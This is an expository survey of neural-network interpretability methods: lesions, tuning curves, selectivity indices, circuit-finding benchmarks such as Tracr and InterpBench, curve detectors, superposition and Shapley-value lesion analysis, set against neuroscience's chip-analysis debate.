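The objection explains why lesioning transistors was unlikely to reveal anything specific to one game. It is weaker against the other analyses, because Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the processor computes, and its adder, registers and decoder are all made of transistors. The better experiment also depends on already knowing that the console stores its program separately from its processor. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have no reason to lesion one instead of the other.

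### Petrucco's argument about learning

Varoquaux told The Economist that neuroscience had made real progress, for instance on how the visual system categorises lines and shapes. Jonas agreed, and compared brain data to the Human Genome Project, which produced useful data but not the immediate leap in understanding people had hoped for. But if the methods are as weak as they seemed on the chip, even partial success in brains needs an explanation.

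Researchers have found human neurons that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. They have also erased specific memories in animals and triggered mating by stimulating chosen cells. In the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* (large language model), the neuroscientist Petrucco thinks nothing comparable turned up in the chip because of "abstraction segregation", the engineers' practice of keeping levels of abstraction independent.

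A programmer needs to know only that the "add" instruction adds, which the chip designer has to guarantee. The designer can therefore rearrange the transistors without affecting the programmer, who can write a new game without consulting the designer. This separation lets one program run on different machines, but it also means that no particular transistor has to correspond to anything that happens on the screen.

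Nervous systems have no such fixed boundaries. Development and learning can change an animal's behaviour only by changing how its neurons connect and fire, and they have to do so gradually, without breaking what already works. Petrucco suggests that this process ties brain activity more closely to the outside world. Training an artificial network is similar, because the algorithm estimates how each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Tuning curves and lesions should therefore reveal more in brains and trained networks than in a chip. As evidence, Petrucco cites the many interpretable units that researchers have found in language models and image classifiers, including some they could use to steer the network's output.

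Petrucco presents this as a guess and asks whether anyone has made the argument more rigorously. The guess fits the chip results well, and it could be tested by training a network in separate parts that have to communicate through a fixed code. If it is right, units inside each part should have less meaningful tuning than units in a network trained as a whole.

The argument gives us a reason to expect tuning in a trained system, but the system may not use the information, as with Marom and colleagues' robot. Lindsay cites several studies of trained networks in which strongly selective units mattered much less than neuroscientists would expect. Petrucco's own conclusion is that neuroscientists can find variables inside a brain or a language model that track the world, and can sometimes change behaviour by manipulating them, but can't yet explain either system as fully as we can explain how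 turning a key starts an engine.

### Lindsay's proposal

If learning makes this much difference, neuroscientists should test their tools on something that has learned. Lindsay proposed in 2022 that they use trained artificial networks. The networks only have to meet the assumptions of the tool being tested, and can otherwise work differently from brains. Similarly, a good method should work on two animal species even if they solve a task differently.

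Some tools don't meet this condition. Most artificial networks have no random noise, so an experimenter studying how noise is correlated between units would have to add some, and the results would depend on how they added it. Lindsay also thinks brain rhythms and local field potentials would be difficult to reproduce in a network. The chip has its own rhythms, so it may remain the better test for methods that analyze such signals.

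Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows what procedure a trained network has learned. When the answer is known, people may read it into their results. Known answers also tend to be simple, because somebody had to think of them. Methods that developers test only on such cases may become good at finding simple mechanisms and miss the much larger variety that training can produce. A method that reveals a mechanism nobody had imagined has passed a harder test. Without a known answer, researchers also have to decide for themselves what would count as understanding the network.

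New experiments take the place of the answer key. Lindsay grades each use of a tool by how far it gets:

1. The analysis finds nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. The result gives some intuition but isn't precise enough to suggest what to do next.
3. The result suggests a specific experiment.
4. Researchers carry out the experiment, and it confirms the insight.

Her worked example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in images with different kinds of visual noise. The tool is demixed principal component analysis, or dPCA, which looks for combinations of units whose activity depends on only one aspect of the task. Suppose one unit's activity is *d* + *n* and another's is *d* − *n*, where *d* depends on the digit and *n* on the noise. Each unit responds to both, so neither tuning curve is easy to interpret. But half the sum of the two activities is *d*, and half the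 difference is *n*:

$$\frac{(d+n)+(d-n)}{2} = d \qquad \frac{(d+n)-(d-n)}{2} = n$$

If dPCA finds no such combinations in the real network, the result is inconclusive. If it finds them, the result suggests that the network keeps information about the digit separate from information about the noise. An experimenter can test this by removing the noise components from the network's activity and running the rest of the network from there. In the two-unit example, both activities would become *d*. If the removed components represent only noise, the network should recognise digits more accurately, and the analysis gets the top grade.

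Lindsay's paper also has a table that grades three tools, dPCA, RSA and tuning curves, on four networks. Its entries illustrate how the results of such a programme could be presented and don't come from actual tests. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, so that failures are published too.

The top grade is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because a wrong explanation can make a correct prediction. For example, accuracy might rise after removing almost any components that vary a lot and matter little. Removing other components of the same size would help rule this out, as Hod and colleagues did with random groups of units. Failures are also ambiguous. If dPCA finds nothing, the tool may be poor, or the network may have no simple structure.

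Lindsay makes the same case in a later paper, which Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* summarises. According to The Transmitter, she told a workshop that the fields studying brains and AI could merge into one, "neural systems understanding", and that neuroscience would probably gain the most.

### Networks with a known program inside

Neuroscientists can't tell whether their algorithms are useful without the data, or whether the data are useful without tested algorithms, a circular problem that Jonas Lab's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes for the fly. Researchers can avoid this problem and still use neural networks with a third kind of test system, in which they choose a program and build a network that runs it.

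Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every symbol in its input. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers recalculate the numbers at each position separately. One of their programs computes what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter "x". For the input "xacx", the compiled network works in two steps:

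- One layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
- An attention layer averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

The network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. Researchers can check any explanation of how the network works against the program.

This network is too easy a test for some methods. The number that holds the mark is 1 for "x" and 0 for everything else, so its tuning curve gives the right answer. Ordinary training usually spreads a feature over many units. Lindner and colleagues made their networks more realistic by training them to run the same program with fewer numbers at each position. The compressed networks dropped unneeded features and stored less important ones with overlap.

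In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to generate a large set of programs with their compiled weights, then trained another network to reconstruct the programs from the weights. This network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its reconstructions did the same thing as the original. Jonas and Kording had no comparable algorithm for the chip's wiring. But the network had learned from many examples from the same compiler, and nobody has a set of ordinary language models paired with the programs they run.

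### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) combined a known program with ordinary training. They assigned each step of the program to a part of a new network, then trained the network to use those parts as intended. To do this, they swapped activity between inputs. Suppose the network is processing "xacx", and they replace the activity of the part that should mark each "x" with its activity for "aaaa". With no "x" marked, the program would output 0 at every position, so the training rewards the network for outputting 0 too.

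This alone wasn't enough, because parts with no assigned step still helped to produce the answer. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activity of those parts as well and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on separate test data. The full collection has 86 networks, and all but one run Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in a language model. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

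The weights look much like those of normally trained networks, and lesions affect accuracy more as they do in those networks than lesions in Tracr's networks do. But the type of lesion matters, as it did for the chip. Replacing a part's activity with its average had an effect only if the program used that part, while setting the activity to zero sometimes had an effect even if the program didn't use it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

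### How well can methods find the program?

In this research, a circuit is the set of parts and connections that a network uses for one task. Gupta and colleagues tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC replaces the signals that connections carry and discards the connections for which this makes little difference. Subnetwork probing trains a filter to select which parts to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of every connection at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. The other two methods are EAP-IG, a more careful version of EAP, and a version of subnetwork probing that filters connections.

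ACDC clearly beat the original subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). If we picked one score from each method at random, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and ordinary EAP did poorly.

EAP's poor result may be partly due to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfection. This would hurt EAP's performance, since the method relies on gradients.

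In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) took an approach similar to the one Wang and Kording used on the chip. They trained a network on examples of known circuits, then tested whether it could find circuits in unfamiliar cases. They used 25 cases to train the network and choose the best design, and 16 for the final test. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.946, although this score can overstate a method's accuracy when true connections are rare, as it did on the chip. Without information about how connections relate to one another, the median was still 0.926, so most of the success came from the properties of individual connections. Another method, which starts from scratch on each case, reached 0.950.

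Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. For those networks, researchers have to score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the network's behaviour.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this kind of score can be trusted. The usual score, called faithfulness, keeps the proposed circuit, replaces the signals on all other connections, and measures how far the output moves from that of the intact network:

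$$F = -\text{mean}\; D_{KL}(p_{\text{intact}} \,\|\, p_{\text{circuit}})$$

Here *p* is the set of probabilities that each version assigns to the possible answers, and *D<sub>KL</sub>* measures the difference between the two sets. A perfect circuit scores 0, and worse ones score below 0.

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in language models trained on ordinary text. They called one circuit better if it more often gave the intact network's answer on new prompts, except on one task, where they counted correct answers instead. A *misranking* occurs when the worse circuit gets the better faithfulness score.

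They first made the circuits by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs were misranked, depending on the task. When the signals were set to zero, the figure reached 53% on one language-model task and 70% on two InterpBench networks, both worse than chance.

They then ran four automatic methods, including ACDC and EAP, and compared the resulting circuits. The table shows how often the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness.

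| Replacement signals | Language models | InterpBench networks |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activity | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which change the conditions in which the circuit works. For example, a unit in the circuit might output max(0, *a* + *b* − 5), where *a* carries the useful information and *b* comes from outside the circuit and is always about 5. In the intact network, the unit outputs about *a* whenever *a* is positive. Replacing *b* with its average changes almost nothing, but replacing it with zero makes the unit output zero unless *a* is above 5. With *b* set to zero, a worse circuit that doesn't depend on *b* could get the higher score.

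To test this explanation, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a search that long might also reverse many correct rankings. Comparing how often it reverses correct and incorrect rankings would show how much of the effect is a genuine repair.

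The measure of which circuit is better has a similar weakness, since it replaces the outside signals with activity from other prompts. Some misrankings under zeroing may therefore be disagreements between two kinds of lesion. Many of the others are between nearly equal circuits. In the experiment with edited circuits, when the signals came from other prompts, half of the 2,879 misranked language-model pairs differed by no more than one percentage point. But 333 pairs differed by at least five points, and those misrankings are harder to dismiss.

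The published circuits are also an unreliable standard. The circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as the full language model on only 34% of new prompts, and three of the four automatic methods did slightly better on average.

### Comparing the test systems

The best test system depends on what the method is for. A neuroscientist wants to use it on a brain, while many machine-learning researchers want to use it on a trained network.

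| Test system | What experimenters know | Resemblance to a brain | Resemblance to an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6502 | Everything from the transistors to the instructions | Low: serial, designed, with a separate program | Low |
| Ordinary trained network | All weights, all activity and the training task, but not the learned procedure | Partial: learned, parallel, made of units that sum their inputs | Complete |
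| Tracr network | The whole program and where each step takes place | Low: parallel, but compiled without learning | Same architecture, but most weights are zero |
| InterpBench network | The program and which parts should carry it out, but not how each part does so | Partial: learned, but towards a program that people chose | Similar weights, but very small and limited to one task |

No test system is both fully understood and closely similar to a brain. Gupta and colleagues suggest using InterpBench as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such small networks is unlikely to give faithful results on the largest language models. Lazebnik made much the same argument about radios. Both arguments assume that the failure isn't caused by a peculiarity of the test system. EAP, for example, may have failed on InterpBench because of the benchmark's tiny gradients, in which case it might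 not fail on a network without them.

Good results on networks with known programs may not carry over to language models either. Geng and colleagues found misrankings about twice as often in language models as in InterpBench networks when the replacement signals came from other prompts. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the known programs may not explain the gap. Still, a researcher who tested only on InterpBench would have underestimated the error rate in language models by about half.

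## Tuned units in image classifiers

If Petrucco's argument about learning is right, tuning curves should reveal more about a trained network than about a chip. Image classifiers are a good place to check because they contain many units with obvious preferences, such as for beds, waterfalls or curves, and an experimenter can lesion any of these units and count the network's new mistakes. If tuning is a good guide to function, lesioning units with strong preferences should usually cause more mistakes than lesioning units without them.

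Most of the experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2023, and at first their results seemed to contradict one another.

### An index of selectivity

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every location in a picture. Each set of weights produces a grid of activities, and researchers usually treat the grid as one unit and average its values.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for single cells. They calculated a unit's average activity for each class of picture and compared the highest average, μ<sub>max</sub>, with the average over all the other classes, μ<sub>rest</sub>:

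$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

If a unit's average activity is 0.9 for cats, its preferred class, and 0.3 over the other classes, its index is the difference (0.6) divided by the sum (1.2), or 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Very different units can have the same index. In a network with ten classes, a unit might respond at 0.9 to cats, dogs, horses and deer, and not at all to the other six. Its average over the nine classes other than cats is then 0.3, so it also scores 0.5. A unit that averages 0.009 for its top class and 0.003 for the others scores 0.5 too, although its signal is a hundred times weaker. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual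 information, which takes such units into account, and got similar results.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

They studied three networks: a small one that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer one that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer one that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They lesioned one unit at a time by holding its activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network did on new pictures. They then compared this damage with the unit's selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the units in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

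For the digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units hardly affected the network. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, lesioning selective units did no more damage than lesioning other units.

Depth may explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises from layer to layer, while lesions do the most damage in early layers, so pooling the layers makes selective units look unimportant. Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately and found that most of the negative correlation came from early layers. In later layers, a unit's selectivity was unrelated to the damage caused by lesioning it.

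The type of lesion mattered here too. Holding a unit at its average activity did more damage than holding it at zero, so the researchers chose zero. This is probably because many of these units are inactive for most pictures, which makes zero a more typical value for them than their average.

The lesions were more informative about whole networks. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels on some of the training pictures, so that a photograph of a lorry might be labelled "cat". A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. They then lesioned increasing numbers of units in random order and tested the networks on their training pictures. Accuracy fell faster in networks that had memorised labels. Among 200 networks of identical design trained without shuffled labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood lesions better than the five that did worst. Across 96 training set-ups,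 robustness to lesions had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new pictures. An experimenter could therefore use lesions to choose a network likely to do well on new pictures, without knowing what any of its units does.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading. They measured selectivity only for classes, and said the result might not apply to units selective for something simpler.

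### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar lesions but measured accuracy for each class. One of their networks recognised 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded strongly to beds. Lesioning that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall drop was small because, with 365 equally common classes, a 23-point fall in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

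Lesioning a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, lesioning the unit cut accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of this could be chance, since a lesion may change the classification of borderline pictures for better or worse, and Zhou and colleagues took each unit's worst result across 365 classes. But chance should produce large gains about as often as large losses, and the gains were slight. Lesioning the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while lesioning randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

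Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduces overall accuracy less than removing other units. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class. The two studies' results were therefore compatible, and they disagreed only because they measured different kinds of damage.

The neuroscience methods worked better on this unit than on any single transistor, because tuning and lesioning gave consistent results. The unit's tuning suggests that it detects beds, and removing it makes the classifier worse at recognizing places that contain beds. On the chip, a lesion might link a transistor to Donkey Kong while its tuning curve linked it to brightness, and neither result correctly described the transistor's function.

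### Networks trained to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, doubted that lesions could settle the question. A lesion removes a unit from a network that learned its task with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit. Redundancy can also hide the importance of the information a unit carries. They also noted that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the class whose accuracy falls most when a unit is removed isn't always the one that activates the unit most strongly.

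They changed the training instead. Training reduces a number called the loss, which normally measures only classification errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α penalises the network for selective units, and a positive α rewards it for them. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at each setting of α. The table shows the results of penalising selectivity.

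| Network and pictures | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 200-class Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, 200-class Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | Fell by about 1 point |

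Rewarding selectivity did harm immediately. Even the smallest reward lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and a large one roughly halved it, to about 25%.

A network might avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, as in Lindsay's two-unit example. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply shifted into combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Each output unit stands for one class and has to be selective, so it makes sense that class information stays easy to recover in the layers just before the output.

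These experiments are better evidence than lesions about what a classifier needs, but weaker evidence about what selective units do in an ordinary classifier. Even if a network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, a network that has one may still depend on it.

### The first few epochs

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks develop selective units if they can do without most of them. They followed a 50-layer ImageNet classifier through its training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (the first pass through the training pictures). In the early and middle layers, it then fell partway back over the next few epochs.

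Lesioning the most selective units also did more damage in those early epochs than later. Ranadive and colleagues then trained the network with Leavitt and Morcos's penalty, which made it clearly less accurate when applied from the start of training but made hardly any difference when applied from epoch 5 onwards.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a barely trained network behaves almost like a linear system, in which every layer carries much the same information. In their account, early layers can then produce crude class signals that later layers pass on, and the selective units are left over once the network finds better solutions. Activity in the early and late layers fits this explanation, since it was very similar at first and then diverged, but the researchers say they don't yet know how early selectivity helps.

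Even in the first epochs, lesioning random units in the early and middle layers did more damage than lesioning selective units. In the last group of layers, lesioning selective units did more damage throughout training. A study of the finished network could have found this difference between layers, but not the temporary role of selective units in learning.

### Results since 2025

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) supports Zhou and colleagues with evidence from audio. It describes 26 units in an audio model that are specific to classical music and jazz. Silencing them affected the model's performance on music genres, while silencing random units had no effect.

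*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) located the face-selective units of a model called Topo-Omni, then tested both stimulation, the opposite of a lesion, and suppression. Pushing the activity of 15% of these units towards the pattern for faces made the model's output indicate a face for nearly every picture. The paper also suppressed the top 10% of the face-selective units and concluded that the model's face recognition depends on them. The stimulation result rules out the possibility that these units are merely active when a face is present, since their activity evidently leads the rest of the model to indicate a face.

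But a network does not always rely on the activity most related to a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports lesions in a vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches. In the deeper half of the network, lesioning the activity patterns associated with one class impaired classification of other classes more than of that class. Deeper layers represented the classes more clearly, but the components that drove the classification differed increasingly from the most active ones, so an experimenter who chose targets by their tuning would have lesioned the wrong components.

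Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, question what the label "selective" means. They searched 35 trained networks for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes, using pictures that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions selective for these categories. Such units appeared reliably in trained networks, but none of 20 untrained networks met the same strict criterion across all three categories. However, testing the same network with a different set of pictures identified very different units. A unit counts as face-selective if it responds more to faces than to anything else in the test set, and many response patterns meet that condition. Some units seemed to depend on superficial cues. Body-selective units, for example, were highly sensitive to whether limbs were visible.

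### Ten curve detectors

A unit can also be sharply tuned to something other than a class. Curves appear in clocks, cups and wheels, so a unit that detects them may have a low class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which lesioning units strongly selective for orientation did more damage than lesioning less selective units. This is the opposite of what Morcos and colleagues found for class selectivity.

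The most thorough study of such units is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). It grew out of a proposal in *Zoom In* that single units, and even single weights, deserve serious investigation. Cammarata and colleagues studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. The work took months rather than the week they had expected.

Their tuning curves plotted each unit's activity against the orientation of a curve. Each unit had a smooth peak at its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activity faded, another's rose. Together the ten covered most orientations. But many of the pictures that excited one of the units most strongly were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues checked this in several ways:

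- They drew artificial curves and varied the orientation and the radius. Some of these simple drawings raised the unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference, and angles had a stronger effect the more they resembled curves.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how the unit had responded. The pictures that excited it strongly were almost all curves.
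- They used the weights to find out which part of a picture was responsible. Before the network turns negative values into zero, a unit's activity is a weighted sum, so each term gives the exact contribution of one earlier unit. In the pictures they examined, these contributions traced out the curves.

The evidence is less clear for weak responses. The unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely fired in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and often for pictures without an obvious curve. When responses were weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its activity. They attribute the rest to noisy pictures and to subtle curves missed during hand-sorting. A barely visible change to a drawing could also shift the units' responses by several standard deviations.

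Many studies of single units rely only on the pictures that excite a unit most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such a picture may not be typical of what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to random static, for example, a program that searches for the picture that excites the unit most may produce a plain grey square. The drawings and the hand-sorting largely answer this objection for the curve detectors. Leavitt and Morcos also warn against assuming that a unit is responsible for a separate part of the task, or that the rest of the network works in the same way. A study of ten units can't justify either assumption.

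### Building the detectors by hand

After tuning curves had established what the ten units detect, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined how the network computes it. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, early units detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines, and the curve detectors combine lines and simpler curves. Each curve detector has positive weights from units that detect lines along its preferred curve. A detector for an arch, for instance, would be excited by a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. The other detectors use nearly the same pattern at different angles, so one explanation covers all ten.

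One of the researchers then built curve detectors by choosing the weights of a new network by hand, without looking at the original weights. The network had around 50,000 parameters. Its responses to drawn curves were close to those of the original units across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes that it handled different colours and textures less well than the originals.

The hand-built units come close to meeting the replacement standard of understanding. The researcher built them from an explanation instead of copying blindly, which makes their success much stronger evidence of understanding. The explanation also specifies a procedure, which is Marr's middle level. A full replacement test would put the units into InceptionV1 and measure how well it still classifies photographs. The trouble with colours and textures suggests that it would lose some accuracy. The explanation is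 least complete at Marr's top level, because the network wasn't explicitly trained to detect curves, and knowing how it detects them doesn't show what the later layers use them for.

### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

In the layer after the curve detectors, one unit looked like another curve detector but also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues eventually realised that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. This single feature explained all of its responses, which their earlier description had captured badly. Other units do respond to unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and they are a serious problem for tuning curves.

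The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network has more features to represent than units, so the features have to share units. For example, four units can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of units.

| Feature | Units switched on |
|---|---|
| Ladder | 1 and 2 |
| Snake | 1 and 3 |
| Bell | 1 and 4 |
| Glove | 2 and 3 |
| Candle | 2 and 4 |
| Tractor | 3 and 4 |

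Unit 1 responds to ladders, snakes and bells, and no single description of it makes sense. But a later unit can detect ladders by adding the activities of units 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. The result is 1 for a ladder and 0 for each of the other five objects. This method fails if a picture contains both a ladder and a tractor, because all four units are then on, just as they would be for a snake and a candle. Sharing units therefore works best for features that seldom appear together.

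Lesioning unit 1 would impair the recognition of ladders, snakes and bells. To study ladders alone, an experimenter would need to record or remove the pattern across units 1 and 2. Many researchers have therefore moved from studying units to studying features, which are directions in the activity of many units. They often find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. In the early layers of InceptionV1, researchers have used this method to separate some polysemantic units into simpler features and to find curve detectors at orientations that the known detectors did not cover.

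Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that there is no unique way to divide a network's activity into features. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network can produce different sets of features, although each set as a whole may cover much the same range of activity. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice to analyze units, features or larger groups as a hypothesis to test.

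In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues searched for units that respond alike in independently trained models, including language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. The number of these shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, doubling the number of units in a model gives about 1.5 times as many shared units, so their share of the total falls by about a quarter.

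The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the others remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which the most useful features have units that represent little else, and the remaining features overlap in ways that differ between networks. On this account, larger models have more clearly tuned units, but those units account for a smaller share of what the model does.

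### Present, used, and for what

Much of the disagreement about selective units comes from conflating three claims that Hu and colleagues distinguish: that a part contains certain information, that the system uses that information, and that the part plays a particular role in the computation.

A tuning curve or a high selectivity index shows that information is present. Hu and colleagues cite research on human vision in which experimenters could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Similarly, the vision transformer's clearest class signals were not the ones that drove its answers.

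To find out whether a system uses the information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected. Zhou and colleagues did this with the bed unit, and the Topo-Omni experimenters did it with faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty instead tested how useful units were for predicting human brain activity. They could still predict it almost as well after removing all the category-selective units from a layer, but their predictions were much worse when they kept only those units. Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task, but a network might still need the selective units to recognise a face.

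Even when a lesion changes behaviour, the result may be compatible with several roles for the lesioned part. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing it disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after permanent damage to it. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so the immediate effect overstates the region's own contribution. In artificial networks, a lesion can instead understate a part's contribution, because later parts sometimes compensate.

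Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation they think a part performs and then find an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results. For example, the bed unit might provide evidence for bedrooms, or it might suppress a competing answer such as "living room". Either way, a lesion would make the network worse at recognising bedrooms. But a classifier calculates a score for each class before it chooses an answer, and the experimenter can read those scores. If the unit provides evidence for bedrooms, the lesion should lower the bedroom score. If it suppresses living rooms, the lesion should raise the living-room score and leave the bedroom score about the same.

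## Lesioning several units at once

Lesioning a single unit can leave a classifier's scores unchanged even when the unit matters, because another unit may do the same job. Suppose a network has two bed units, *A* and *B*, and either one is enough for it to recognise a bedroom. Lesioning only one of them does no damage because the other still works. An experimenter who tested each unit in turn would conclude that neither matters, although lesioning both together would leave the network unable to recognise bedrooms.

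*Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques in animals, describes two brain regions that can each set off rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Permanently losing one causes an animal only passing difficulty with these movements, but losing both causes lasting difficulty. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where lesioning two units together did more damage than the two single lesions added up.

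### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value* gives each bed unit some credit. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The calculation here starts with both units lesioned and restores them one at a time, in each possible order. The network recovers completely when the first unit returns, whether that is *A* or *B*, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each unit ½, whereas the single lesions gave each zero.

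For *n* units, the value of unit *i* is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\big]$$

Here *R* runs over all *n*! orders in which the units could return. *S<sub>i</sub>*(*R*) is the set of units already working when unit *i* returns, and *v* is the network's performance with only those units working. The units' values add up to the intact network's performance minus its performance with every unit lesioned. A unit that never affects performance has a value of zero. A negative value means that the network performs better, on average, without the unit.

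Each unit can be intact or lesioned, so testing every combination of *n* units takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests. That is 524,288 tests for 19 units and about 2.25 quadrillion for 51, which would take some 71 million years at one test per second. Researchers therefore pick perhaps 1,000 orders of the units at random and average over those. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, which applies the method to models of brain networks, reports practically the same values from 1,000 orders as from 10,000, though other systems may need more.

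### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single lesions with Shapley values on a network small enough to inspect by hand. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections, and it plays Space Invaders, one of the games Jonas and Kording ran on their chip. Twelve of the neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six stand for the possible actions. An evolutionary algorithm chose the wiring and the weights. The network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and about 1,650 for a person. Shuffling its weights lowers the score to 129, which shows that it has learned something.

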